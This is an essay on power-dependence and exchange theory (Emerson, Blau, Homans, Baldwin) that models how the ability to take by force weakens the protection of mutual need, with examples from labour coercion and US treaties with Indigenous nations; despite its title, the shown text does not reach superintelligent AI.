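# Mutual need and the use of force: what exchange theory assumes, and what follows for superintelligent AI

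## What does power-dependence theory say about mutual need?

Power-dependence theory holds that one party has power over another to the extent that the other wants something from it and cannot easily get that thing elsewhere. The American sociologist Richard Emerson set out the theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). The encyclopedia entry *Social Exchange Theory* records that researchers have since applied the theory, and the wider approach to which it belongs, to families, dating, workplaces and dealings between organizations. The theory implies that when need is mutual, meaning that each of two parties wants something the other has or does, both have power and neither can treat the other just as it likes.

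Power-dependence theory belongs to exchange theory, a family of theories that explain social life by the benefits people exchange. In *Social Behavior as Exchange* (1958), the founding statement of exchange theory, George Homans proposed treating all interaction as a trade in goods, including approval and prestige as well as money. In his account, people compare what they get with what they give up, including the chance to do something else, and they value each additional unit of the same reward less than the last.

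His main real-life case came from fieldwork by the sociologist Peter Blau among sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency. The agents had to write careful reports on whether firms were obeying the law and often got stuck. The rules told them to ask their supervisor, but the supervisor also rated them, so they asked capable colleagues instead. The helper lost working time but gained prestige. The agent who asked got a better report but had to admit to being less able. One or two of the experts refused to help anybody, and their colleagues did not like them much for it.

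### Emerson's definitions

Emerson argued that power belongs to a relation between two actors, who can be people or groups. He began by criticising colleagues who would go into a town, ask who the powerful people were, rank them, and call the ranking a power structure. A person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so calling someone powerful is empty unless we add over whom.

In Emerson's definition, actor A depends on actor B when B's actions can help A achieve its goals. The amount of this dependence, written Dab, rises with how much A wants those goals (Emerson's term is "motivational investment") and falls with how available they are to A outside the relation with B. The burden of using an alternative also counts. An employee with other job offers close to home depends less on their current employer than one whose only other offer requires a long commute. Emerson calls the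 two relationships "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", but he committed himself only to their directions and left the exact way the two quantities combine to later research.

Emerson defines the power of A over B, written Pab, as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Because the definition concerns what A could do, A may have this power for years without making a single unwelcome demand. Emerson did not limit power to one sphere of life. Someone who depends on another person for love and respect may end up committing crimes for them.

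He then tied the two ideas together in a pair of equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, so one can rise without the other falling. The sociologist Edward Lawler (1992) pointed this out in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, though many writers on power had missed it. If two countries each become the only supplier of something the other values, each gains power over the other, and the total power in the relationship grows even though neither has gained an advantage over the other.

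Emerson called the difference Pab − Pba the power advantage of A. When it is zero, the relation is in balance, but the two people can still have power over each other. He compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who murdered a boy together in 1924. Both pairs may be in balance, but Leopold and Loeb had a degree of power over each other that casual friends do not.

Unlike Emerson, Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, reserved the word "power" for what remains after subtracting the restraints that the weaker side can impose, so equal mutual influence counts as a lack of power. Emerson's usage is better for studying mutual need, because Blau's puts two people who could ruin each other's lives in the same class as two strangers. Subtraction also requires a common unit. The political scientist David Baldwin (1978), in *Power and Social Exchange*,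 gave an example in which A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, and we can't say which of them has more power. Baldwin aimed the objection at Blau and Homans, but it applies equally to Emerson's power advantage, which is easy to write down but often hard to measure.

### Four ways back to balance

Suppose B depends on A more than A depends on B, which gives A the advantage. Emerson thought such relations were unstable, because the advantage tempts A to make demands, and those demands give B a reason to change something. Each party's dependence rests on how much it wants what the other provides and whether it can get it elsewhere, so exactly four changes can move the relation back towards balance: B can want less, B can find other sources, A can come to want more, or A can lose other sources.

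B may also come to mind the stronger party's demands less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and suggested that it might explain the apparently painless submission of people in low castes. It makes B's position more bearable but doesn't change the imbalance, so B is just as exposed to the next demand.

His example is about children who want playmates. A and B are equally keen on playing together, equally good at it, and have nobody else to play with. Their relationship is balanced, and they might work out rules about taking turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B, so A now has another possible playmate. Without anyone planning or even understanding it, B starts agreeing to A's proposals more often, and A slowly becomes the boss.

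B might respond by losing interest in playing with other children at all, which Emerson called withdrawal. This reduces A's power, but B gives up the play B wanted. Emerson expected withdrawal mainly where circumstances blocked the other ways of reducing A's power.

B might instead find new playmates. If B befriends C, the three children form a closed triangle and, under the assumptions of the example, are all in the same position. If B befriends a newcomer, D, the children form a longer chain in which some pairs are balanced but the chain as a whole is not.

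A friendship between B and C can also turn into a coalition, in which they deal with A as a single party. A then loses an alternative, because A can no longer play with one while ignoring the other. In the triangle, by contrast, B and C only gain each other as extra playmates. Emerson saw the organization of labour as a coalition on a historic scale, and he thought the same process lay behind ordinary authority. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor.

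The remaining option is to make A want more from the relation, usually by giving A status. To illustrate this, Emerson switched from the playground example to a group of five members with made-up scores. The group's dependence on its most valued member is 5, but his dependence on the group is only 1 because other groups would be glad to have him. He is therefore the most likely to leave. Prestige is easy for the others to give and many people want it badly, so the group gives him prestige, his dependence rises to 5, and the group gains some control over him.

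Emerson's evidence was thin. He listed six findings from two experiments, among them that people conform more to a group when they want more from it and less when other groups accept them, but he gave no figures. Lawler's review of later bargaining experiments gives some figures. Pairs of people exchanged offers over several rounds, each on behalf of an imaginary group, without knowing what a given deal was worth to the other side. The experimenters varied how good a deal each could expect from someone else. When both had poor prospects elsewhere, usually more than half of the pairs reached agreement (75% and 63% in Lawler's examples). When both had good prospects, 13% and 19% did in his examples. High mutual dependence also led bargainers to concede more. So mutual need pushes people towards a deal, at least in a laboratory, though the deal can still be bad for somebody.

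### An employer and an expert

In a hypothetical example, a factory has an old furnace and one engineer who understands it. Her work is worth $300,000 a year to the factory, which pays her $100,000 and so gains $200,000. With the best replacement it could find at the same salary, it would gain $110,000. Her next-best job pays $60,000 and is otherwise just as pleasant.

Blau measured dependence by this kind of gap, between what somebody gets from a supplier and what the second-best option would bring. On that measure, the firm's dependence on the engineer is $90,000 and hers on the firm is $40,000, so Emerson's equations give her a power advantage of $50,000. But the firm also has power over her, because it can cut her pay or give her unpleasant duties until the job is worth no more to her than the other one. She can hold out for a raise of up to $90,000, beyond which the firm would do better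 with the replacement. Her salary can therefore settle anywhere between $60,000 and $190,000, and the equations do not determine where.

This is how mutual need protects each side. The firm cannot dominate the engineer freely, because past a certain point she will leave and someone worse will run the furnace. She cannot dominate the firm either, because leaving would cost her $40,000 a year, and the firm may well know it. An engineer with an equally good job waiting would lose nothing by leaving if the firm refused her demands.

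The case also illustrates the balancing operations. If the firm raises her salary to $125,000, each side's gap becomes $65,000 and the relation is in balance. The firm has made itself less vulnerable by making the job more valuable to her, which is why Emerson could count extra pay as a form of status. The firm could instead train an apprentice. Once the apprentice could leave it $190,000 ahead at the original salary, the firm's dependence on the engineer would drop to $10,000, and her power would drop with it, even though she knew as much about the furnace as before.

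Her protection therefore depends on being hard to replace as well as useful. Emerson suspected that people value a baseball pitcher above a center fielder largely because good pitchers are harder to find. The sociologist David Mechanic counted replaceability among the factors behind the surprising power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates. Blau added that a small employer may need a particular employee badly enough to lose any power over that person, while a large employer needs a workforce but can tolerate losing any single member. A firm and its staff can thus need each other a great deal even though the firm hardly needs any one employee, unless the employees act together.

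Blau's law-enforcement agents also fit the pattern. Everyone else wanted the experts' help, but the less able agents did not become subservient to them. Asking too often was humiliating, so the less able agents traded help in pairs and threes with colleagues of about their own level. This help was worse, but they could return it. In Emerson's terms, they had found another source, which limited what the experts could demand.

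Even a party with a clear advantage may do badly by pressing it. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that quarrels over fairness in unequal relations make the two sides deal with each other less often and gain less from each exchange, and that this damage grows faster as mutual dependence rises. Beyond some point, the stronger side gets a larger share of a much smaller total and would have been better off with an equal partner. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 support the prediction. This result is stronger than Emerson's equations, which describe how far A could push B but not whether A would benefit from doing so.

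So far, each party's power has come from its ability to refuse. The engineer can stop tending the furnace, and the firm can stop paying her. But need also gives each side a motive to control the other, as Emerson remarked, and refusal gives a party power only while the other side can't take what it needs. Baldwin notes that a man who wants a loaf of bread can pay the marked price or pull out a gun. Blau listed force among the ways to avoid dependence, and Emerson discussed coercive power only in a footnote. Suppose everything the engineer knows about the furnace is in a notebook in her desk, and the firm can break into the desk without fearing the police. The firm needs that knowledge as much as before, and she still needs her salary. How much power does she have left if the firm can simply take the notebook?

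## Where did Blau, Emerson and Homans put force?

On Blau's account, the engineer loses whatever power the notebook gave her. Blau counted the ability to use force among the things that make people independent of others, along with having something to trade or another supplier. The firm still needs the knowledge but can now get it without her agreement, so it has no reason to do as she says.

Emerson and Homans did not put the matter this way. Like Blau, they discussed coercion, but the step from "A needs what B has" to "B has power over A" works only if A can't simply take what B has. Later writers disagree about how much room the three left for force. Some have concluded that exchange theory leaves it out altogether, which is a stronger claim than the texts support.

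### Blau's definitions of exchange and power

In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, Blau set the limits of exchange by describing two kinds of transfer that fall just outside it. A man may hand over his money because a robber has a gun, or give it to the poor because his conscience demands it, without expecting thanks. Blau admitted that a theorist could describe the holdup as a trade of money for life, and the gift as a trade of money for the approval of the giver's own superego, but he thought it "preferable" to exclude both. That leaves voluntary actions that people take because of the returns they expect from others. A man who gives to beggars for their gratitude, and stops giving to the ungrateful, is still taking part in exchange.

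Blau's exclusion of the holdup is therefore a decision about how to use the word "exchange". He did not claim that force is rare or that sociologists can ignore it. According to Baldwin, Blau kept the concept narrow partly because he feared that a theory in which everything counts as exchange would be true by definition, and partly because he thought that "nothing is gained" by forcing power into the language of exchange. Baldwin complained that Blau asserted the second point without proving it.

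Blau returns to force in his chapter on power. A customer can get a diamond ring from a jeweler by paying for it, and a gangster can get it by pulling a gun. On the broadest definitions, both have power over the jeweler because both make him do what they want. Blau wanted to distinguish the two cases, so he defined power in terms of penalties and treated influence through rewards as something else. Physical coercion, or the threat of it, is then the extreme case of power, which also includes the threat of dismissal, a fine or social disgrace.

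The two chapters do not quite fit together. In the first, Blau treats the holdup as physical coercion and therefore as involuntary. About twenty-five pages later, he writes that power always involves an element of choice, because its target could accept the punishment instead of obeying, and that this separates power from direct physical coercion. But the man facing the gun has that choice too. The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* makes a better distinction. Someone who drags, imprisons or kills another person does not need that person to decide anything. A threat works only if its target decides to comply, so it fails against someone who has already decided to die for a cause. By this distinction, a gangster who orders the jeweler to hand over the ring is compelling him, while one who knocks him out and empties the display case is taking.

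### Blau's alternatives to compliance

Blau built his account of power from Emerson's. Emerson started from an unbalanced relation and asked what might balance it. Blau called this focus "unfortunate" because it drew attention away from his own question, which was what makes relations unbalanced.

Blau thought that people who need a service from someone have four ways to avoid submitting to the supplier. They can offer a service that the supplier wants badly enough to trade for, get what they need from someone else, coerce the supplier, or resign themselves to doing without, perhaps by finding a substitute. People who cannot or will not do any of these have to do what the supplier wants, because the supplier can make continued service conditional on compliance.

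Most of Blau's list matches Emerson's balancing operations. Doing without is Emerson's withdrawal, going elsewhere is his search for new sources, and offering something in return resembles making the stronger party want more from the relation. Emerson's remaining operation is forming a coalition, but Blau lists force instead. When Blau explains the use of force, he adds that people can win independence by forming coalitions strong enough to enforce their demands, and he cites Emerson's page on coalitions in a footnote.

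In Emerson's playground example, B and C form a coalition that gains power over A by leaving A with nobody else to play with, and they don't need to hit anyone. Blau distinguished this kind of power from coercion. He wrote that a union threatens an employer in two ways. It makes the employer depend on the union for labor, and it can coerce the employer, for instance by occupying the plant in a sit-down strike. He thought the two were inseparable in practice.

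Blau summed up the scheme in a table with a row for each way of avoiding compliance. The row for force reads:

| Alternative to compliance | Condition of independence | Requirement of power | Structural implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take by force | Coercive force | Law and order | Organization and differentiation |

The second column lists what the needy party must have to escape dependence, and the third lists what the supplier must have to keep its power. The last column lists the questions that follow for a sociologist, such as how people organize to mobilize power and how they struggle for control of the state.

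"Law and order" is the most revealing entry in the table. Anybody whose power comes from owning what others need has to stop them from seizing it. Blau thought the two most important strategies for protecting such power were probably support for law and order and resistance to political control over exchange. An owner has reason to want both, because a government strong enough to stop workers from seizing a factory is also strong enough to set their wages. So an employer who bargains peacefully with an employee still relies on force, which the police provide.

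Blau gave three reasons why a party that needs a benefit might be unable to get it by force: the party may be too weak, social norms may effectively prohibit coercion, or the benefit may lose its significance when given under duress, as love and social approval do. If a manager orders the staff to applaud, nobody who knows about the order will take the applause as a compliment. Weakness and norms can change, since the weak can arm themselves and governments can collapse, but becoming stronger doesn't help a coercer get a benefit that duress spoils.

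### Need without dependence

Blau's main argument about power was that supplying benefits people cannot get elsewhere gives the supplier a very strong claim to power over them, provided that they need the benefits and cannot obtain them by force. A party that can coerce the supplier is therefore not dependent in Blau's sense, however great its need. Blau wrote that people who coerce a supplier establish domination over him, so a firm that needs the engineer, and would otherwise be in her power, can instead dominate her by using force.

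He also wrote that force is a perfect protection against other people's power, since killing or jailing a man ends any threat he poses. But he called it an "imperfect tool" for exercising power, because people can choose even death over compliance.

This limit bears on the claim that force makes its user independent, but Blau did not work out how. In his list, the needy party coerces the supplier into providing a service, while in his table it takes what it needs by force. The two are equivalent only if the needy party needs an object. The firm can take the engineer's notebook. But if it needs her to listen to the furnace every morning and adjust the valves by ear, guards can bring her to the furnace and she can still refuse, or do the job badly and blame the furnace. So although force ends the firm's dependence on her for the notebook, it only reduces the firm's dependence on her for the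 work.

Blau concluded that because people can refuse even at gunpoint, coercive force differs "only in degree" from the power of someone who supplies needed benefits, though he called the degree important. *Exchange Versus Power* (1999), a polemic in an economics journal of the free-market Austrian school, quotes the remark as a symptom of sociologists' inability to recognize coercion. This is harsh, since Blau had excluded the holdup from the concept of exchange some thirty pages earlier. The polemic still has a point, though for a reason it does not give. Blau's remark concerns cases in which the target can frustrate the coercer by refusing, but refusal has no such effect when the coercer can simply take what he wants.

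### Emerson's ninth footnote

The sociologist Linda Molm (1997), in *Punishment and coercion*, writes that Homans and Blau explicitly excluded punishment and coercive power from social exchange, and that Emerson did so implicitly. Exchange theorists counted the costs that people incur through their own part in an exchange, such as the working time an expert loses by helping a colleague, but not the costs that one person imposes on another. Molm makes an exception for the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who wanted a theory of every kind of interdependence between two people and so included punishment. She considers the exclusion of punishment unnecessary, and objects that it prevents researchers from comparing power based on rewards with power based on punishments.

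She is right about Blau's definition of exchange, although his book also deals with power, which he defined in terms of penalties. Her claim about Emerson is more doubtful because of his ninth footnote. The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had distinguished five bases of power: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise, and the wish to resemble someone attractive. In the footnote, Emerson wrote that his concept of dependence was general enough to cover "most if not all" of them. He did not say which it might miss or work through an example.

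Emerson's definitions let us explain threats without a separate theory, though he did not do so himself. When a gangster threatens to kill a jeweler, the jeweler wants to stay alive, and at that moment only the gangster can grant that wish. The jeweler's dependence on the gangster is therefore enormous. Because Emerson equates one person's power over another with the other's dependence, the gangster's power over the jeweler is enormous too.

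Emerson's equation is harder to apply to the jeweler's power over the gangster, because the gangster also wants something from the jeweler. For Emerson, to depend on someone is to depend on what they do. If the ring is in a safe that only the jeweler can open, the gangster does depend on him, and the jeweler seems to have a little power. If the ring is lying on the counter, the gangster needs no action from the jeweler, unless standing still counts as one. On a strict reading of the definition, the gangster's dependence is then zero, however much he wants the ring.

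So Emerson's wording can be sensibly applied to force, but he never applied it that way. In his main examples (children at play, a girl and the young man who takes her out, and builders who need a loan), people get what they want only if somebody cooperates. Wanting more therefore goes together with depending more, and a reader can easily forget that the two differ. His four balancing operations don't mention force either, though one of them could include it. If the weaker party buys a gun, the stronger party has a new and pressing interest in the relationship, because they want to avoid being shot.

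Molm's word "implicitly" is thus fair to the cases Emerson discussed, but his definitions cover more than those cases. Her judgment also fits much of the later research. *Interpersonal Power* notes that most of the evidence on when people use power and when others comply comes from voluntary relations.

### Homans changed his book

Homans changed his treatment of coercion between the 1961 and 1974 editions of *Social Behavior*. Baldwin reports Homans as saying that the first edition does not contain the word "power". The 1974 edition has a chapter on power and authority, with a section on coercive power. Molm nevertheless cites the two editions together as a work that excludes coercion.

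In that chapter, as Baldwin describes it, Homans analysed "your money or your life" as an exchange, and showed how it resembles ordinary trade and how it differs. In his account, people can exchange threats and punishments for rewards, or for other threats and punishments. Molm's statement that Homans explicitly excluded coercion can therefore be true, at most, of the 1961 edition. Homans suspected that coercion was much less common than non-coercive power. He also objected to recognizing power only where there are orders and threats, since an employer who offers good pay and finds people eager to accept it has also got his way.

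Homans's general definition of power rests on what sociologists call the principle of least interest. Each party compares what it gets from the exchange with what it would get otherwise, and the one who gains less, at least as the other sees it, has the power. Suppose a robber lets his victim live in return for $80. The victim gains his life by complying and the robber gains $80, so the robber gains less and has the power. The definition identifies the right party, but it also implies that the victim benefits more from the robbery than the robber does.

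Baldwin found other faults in the definition. Like Blau's idea of net power, it seems to require a common scale, here for two people's subjective gains. It also leaves unclear whether the real gains matter or only the weaker party's beliefs about them, which makes a difference if the robber's gun is a toy.

### Baldwin's case for treating threats as exchange

Baldwin nevertheless thought that Homans was moving in the right direction. He wanted political scientists and sociologists to describe power and exchange in a single vocabulary, and he didn't think threats were a great obstacle to this. A robber's demand of "your money or your life" can be rephrased as an offer to let the victim keep his life in exchange for his money. Baldwin suspected that people resist this wording largely because they associate the robber's phrase with outlaws. A doctor may tell a patient that he will die within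 a year unless he can afford an expensive operation. The patient must also choose between his money and his life, but hardly anyone objects to calling his payment an exchange.

Baldwin also rejected the view that exchange is voluntary while power makes people act against their will. People cannot say whether they are willing to work eight hours a day on an assembly line until they know the wage. Baldwin knew very few professors who would do it for three dollars an hour and very few who would refuse a million. Willingness depends on what a person stands to gain or lose by each choice, and a threat changes that just as a wage does. He also expected a shared vocabulary to have practical benefits. Anyone studying how one country might influence another should consider bribes as well as threats, and exchange theory would remind people who study power that getting one's way usually has costs.

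Baldwin's argument brings threats into exchange theory, but he conceded that some kinds of power do not fit. If A secretly turns up the heating in B's room, B will take off a sweater, but A has not offered B anything and B does not know that A is involved. The concession matters more than Baldwin suggested, because theft has the same structure and so also falls outside the theory. A firm that opens the engineer's desk at night makes her no offer, and nothing it does depends on her answer.

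### Better or worse off than what?

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation against which we measure gain and loss. Blau saw that this was a problem for his division between power and exchange. Suppose someone wants a service from you. He can threaten to take $100 if you refuse, or promise you $100 if you agree. Either way, you end up $100 better off by agreeing than by refusing. Blau replied that the starting point distinguishes the two, because only the threat can leave you poorer than you were before. He added that people probably feel more compelled by the need to avert a loss than by the chance of a gain.

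Blau worried more that people come to expect regular rewards. A salary starts as a reward, but after a few years the employee counts on the money, and losing it is a punishment. Blau therefore widened his definition of power to include withholding rewards that someone supplies regularly. By this test your employer has power over you, because he can take away something you are used to, while another firm offering a better job can only tempt you.

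The test does not always give a clear result. An employer may see the Christmas bonus as a special treat while the staff see it as part of their pay, so they disagree about whether its absence is a penalty. Blau let the analyst choose whose view to adopt, depending on the purpose of the analysis.

Baselines can also move down. Baldwin pointed out that a mugging is over too quickly for the victim to get used to the idea of dying, so the mugger's offer of life does not seem generous. In a hijacked plane or a concentration camp, people have time to adjust, and there are stories of victims thanking their captors for letting them live. If the victim's expectations set the baseline, a captor can turn a threat into an offer by waiting until the victim expects to die.

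Philosophers have the same problem of choosing a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces it to an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Most accounts of coercion since then have asked how a threat changes the victim's situation relative to some baseline, but they disagree about which one. According to *Notes to Coercion*, which accompanies an encyclopedia article on the subject, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. The notes also describe a theorist who would call it coercion if Smith offered, for a fee, to change a television habit that Jones deplores, though this is only an offer if the baseline is Smith's usual behavior.

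However, the distinction is more than a matter of wording. *Interpersonal Power* grants that withholding a reward amounts to imposing a penalty, and concludes that the two are almost impossible to study separately. But it also reports French and Raven's finding that people resist coercion itself, on top of any dislike of the task, and do not resist reward in this way.

### What the victim can refuse

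We can judge whether mutual need protects anyone without settling the baseline, by asking what each side loses if the other refuses. Suppose the customer in Blau's example would pay up to $5,000 for the ring and the jeweler would sell it for $3,000 or more (the figures are invented). If the jeweler refuses, the customer goes home without a ring, so the jeweler can hold out for any price up to $5,000.

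Suppose that the gangster also values the ring at $5,000, and that it is lying on the counter. If the jeweler refuses to hand it over, the gangster shoots him and takes it. The gangster would pay perhaps $200 to avoid the noise and the more serious crime. This $200 is the jeweler's leverage, meaning the most he could get in return for cooperating. It is 96% less than his leverage over the customer, although the gangster wants the ring just as much.

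Calling the robbery an exchange changes none of these figures. *Exchange Versus Power* mocks sociologists for turning robbery into trade by replacing "or" with "for" in the robber's demand. It objects on political grounds that a theory which blurs coercion and consent will end up excusing coercion. A simpler objection to taking comfort in the new wording is that the jeweler, unlike a seller, can't name a price.

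Baldwin's doctor differs from the robber here too, because the doctor and patient need each other's consent. Even a desperate patient who is charged a fortune can haggle or look for another surgeon, since the doctor can't collect the fee unless the patient agrees. Baldwin may well be right that the same vocabulary covers both cases, but the patient has much to bargain with and the robber's victim doesn't.

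Baldwin could have replied with an argument he drew from the political scientist Jack Nagel, that when A has to go to some trouble to overcome B's reluctance, the trouble is a sign of B's power over A. A criminal who must break the law to get his way has changed his own behavior, perhaps giving up a great deal to do so, so Baldwin doubted that the relation between a criminal and his victim is as one-sided as it looks. Nagel later retreated from this argument, writing that the effects a weak party has on a strong one are not generally power, because they need not follow from what the weak party wants. Baldwin answered that these effects sometimes do follow from what the weak party wants.

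The jeweler's case suggests that a victim can bargain only with the costs that his cooperation would spare the robber. The gangster has paid for a gun and a getaway car and spent a week watching the shop. These are real costs of the robbery, but he has already incurred them by the time he walks in, whatever the jeweler says. With the ring on the counter, the jeweler's cooperation would spare him only $200.

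## Why does mutual need protect less once one party can take?

The jeweler could charge the gangster only $200 because the gangster needed the ring but hardly needed the jeweler. If the gangster had wanted his grandfather's watch repaired, shooting the jeweler would have been a mistake. So how much need protects people from someone who can use force depends on what that person needs from them.

### Things, actions and willing actions

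Suppose A can use force against B. A may need a thing B holds, such as grain or land, or work B can do, such as digging a ditch. A may also need something B has to give willingly, such as honest advice or affection, because advice and affection are worth little when they come only from fear.

In Emerson's sense, A depends on B for the digging and the affection, but not for grain that A can simply carry out of B's barn.

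In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling also distinguished taking from compelling. Brute force, he argued, works only when the victim's collaboration isn't needed. A policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman needs a hold that hurts until the man complies. Schelling regarded such coercion as a bargain, though a dirty one. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will stop the pain, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey.

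Schelling uses Genghis Khan as an example of a man who discovered the difference. Early in his career, Genghis Khan exterminated the people he defeated because he believed they could never become friends. Later he marched captives in front of his army as the first potential victims of any resistance. He kept them alive because they were useful to him, but this gave them only limited protection.

Employers have needed other people's labor for thousands of years and have often used force to get it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, cite an estimate that over 12.3 million people were still in forced labor at the time. In their model, an employer buys "guns", which stand for anything from armed guards to the confiscation of identity papers. The employer uses them to get workers to accept the job, because a worker who refuses gets whatever life elsewhere offers,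 minus the harm the guns can do. A worker who accepts still chooses how hard to work, so the employer also sets wages and punishments that depend on output. The model fits the finding that coerced laborers often earn almost as much as comparable free ones, although they are much worse off.

Some work is harder to compel. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea, in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), distinguished work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care, and compared pain with ordinary rewards as ways of getting people to do each. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite him for the view that coercion is relatively rare in work that takes care. An overseer can count the baskets a frightened worker has filled more easily than he can tell whether the worker has been gentle with a sick horse.

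Affection resists force because, as Blau argued, duress spoils it, although A may settle for a good imitation. Advice is a less clear case. A asks for it because A doesn't know the answer, so A may be unable to tell whether a terrified adviser is being truthful. But A can check some advice, such as the combination to a safe, and threats can extract that kind almost as well as they can extract digging.

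### A limit on what B can charge

We can express these differences in a formula that neither Emerson nor Blau wrote down. Blau measures dependence as the gap between what a supplier provides and the second-best option, and the formula follows if we treat force as the second-best option.

Let V be what B's benefit is worth to A, and p the price A pays if they trade. If A uses force instead, A loses a share q of the value (the loss under duress) and bears a cost f (the cost of force). A then has three options:

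- Trade leaves A with V − p.
- Force leaves A with (1 − q)V − f.
- Doing without leaves A with nothing.

A does at least as well by trading as by using force when V − p is at least (1 − q)V − f, which simplifies to:

p ≤ qV + f

A also won't give more for the benefit than it is worth. B's leverage, the most B can get for supplying the benefit, is therefore the smaller of V and qV + f.

Emerson would probably have accepted force as an alternative with a cost, since he insisted on counting the costs of alternatives. But force fits awkwardly, because his alternatives lie outside the relation between A and B, and robbing B happens within it.

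The following cases all have V = 100:

| What A wants from B | q | f | qV + f | B's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain behind strong walls | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| A lightly guarded crop, part of which a raid would trample | 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Unguarded gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affection | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Seizing the walled grain would cost A twice what the grain is worth, so A can only buy it or do without, and B can charge as much as if force were impossible. B can also charge the full 100 for affection, even without defenses, because A would get nothing by forcing it. The owner of the crop can charge 30, while the owner of the gold can charge nothing, however much the gold is worth.

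In Emerson's theory, the more A wants what B provides, the more power B has. This holds only weakly when A can take it by force. If the crop becomes worth 1,000 instead of 100, B's leverage rises from 30 to 210, but A's gain from a raid rises from 70 to 790. If force would get A the full benefit, A's greater need adds to B's leverage only until the benefit is worth as much as force would cost. Suppose seizing B's cattle would cost A 50. B is safe if the herd is worth 40 to A. If it is worth 60, B can charge no more than 50, and A would rather raid than go without.

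The engineer with the notebook is in the same position. Suppose opening her desk would cost the firm $2,000 in locksmith's fees and embarrassment, and a replacement with her notes could run the furnace as well as she does. Then she can get at most $2,000, whereas before she could hold out for a raise of up to $90,000 a year.

### When B's own costs are too high

Parting with the crop also has a cost for B. If that cost is 20, any price from 20 to A's limit of 30 leaves B no worse off than if A had stayed away, and A no worse off than after a raid. If the cost is 40, no such price exists, because A will not pay more than 30 and B would not freely accept less than 40. A raid is worth 70 to A, so A uses force.

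The raid is wasteful as well as unjust. A peaceful sale would have produced a total gain of 60, the difference between what the crop is worth to A and what it costs B. The raid gives A 70 and costs B 40, a net gain of 30. The other 30 is lost to trampled crops and the cost of raiding.

A may not need to carry out the raid. If B expects to lose the crop anyway, B will accept 10 for it, and both may call this a sale. But it is a sale only in the sense that the holdup was an exchange, because B ends up 30 worse off than if A had left B alone. The same pressure applies when B's cost is only 20. Without force, the price could settle anywhere between 20 and 100. With force available, B would rather take 1 than be robbed, so the price could settle anywhere between 0 and 30. B's leverage can get B at most 30, and B may get much less.

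### Buying land and seizing it

The United States dealt with Indigenous nations over land for a century, a nearly pure case of one party needing what another holds. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, report that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army. It feared an invasion from Canada, and the Indigenous nations were formidable opponents who might ally with a European power. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few settlers who had intruded on Indian land would cost the other inhabitants a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

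The settler population then grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which increased the demand for land. Carlos and colleagues point out that this could have strengthened the Indigenous nations, who owned the land, if their property rights had been secure. Instead, the language of the agreements became harsher over the century. In 1851, more than a hundred nations in California signed treaties giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. A Californian senator explained the rejection by saying that the land set aside for the nations included minerals and that the whole Army couldn't keep miners out.

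The contrast between Michigan and Georgia is stronger evidence. In the 1830s the government pressed Indigenous communities in Michigan to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think these communities resisted more successfully than others probably because fewer settlers wanted their land. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on part of their territory. The Army marched them to Oklahoma. If being needed protected people, the Cherokee should have been safer than the communities in Michigan.

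The history doesn't isolate the effect of need, because the cost of force fell over the same period. The Supreme Court weakened Indigenous title in a series of rulings, and the country kept a standing army after the Civil War. In Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's 1994 economic model, as The American Conservative summarizes it, settlers and Indians chose between raiding and trading according to the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, another summary, adds that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes. V rose and f fell, and either change could have produced this pattern.

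Jefferson's complaint also helps to define f. The intruders would have gained the land while taxpayers paid for the war. In the formula, f is the cost to whoever decides to use force, which may be a small part of the total. Squatters later gained enough political influence to win the right to buy land they had occupied illegally. A government that answers to squatters has less reason to consider the costs they impose on others.

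### Emerson's balancing operations with force allowed

Emerson's weaker party could limit the stronger party's demands in four ways. They work much less well when the stronger party can take.

If B withdraws, meaning that B stops wanting what A offers, A can still take what B has. A child who no longer cares about playing can ignore the boss of the playground, but a farmer who no longer wants the raider's cloth still has a full barn to raid. Nothing in qV + f depends on what B wants. Withdrawal may even lose B a deal. If the farmer would once have sold the crop for cloth worth 20 and now insists on 40, his price is above the limit of 30. Withdrawal can defeat a threat, but only if B stops caring about whatever A threatens, since, as Schelling observed, making people suffer requires a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose.

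Finding another source of what A provides doesn't protect B's land either, because B can't move the land. Alternatives help workers more, because workers can sometimes leave. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers with better options elsewhere do less work in equilibrium, so coercing them is less profitable and employers do it less. A new partner can also help if it is willing to fight. When France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, the Indigenous nations there lost a counterweight to the British, which changed their bargaining position even though their land was the same.

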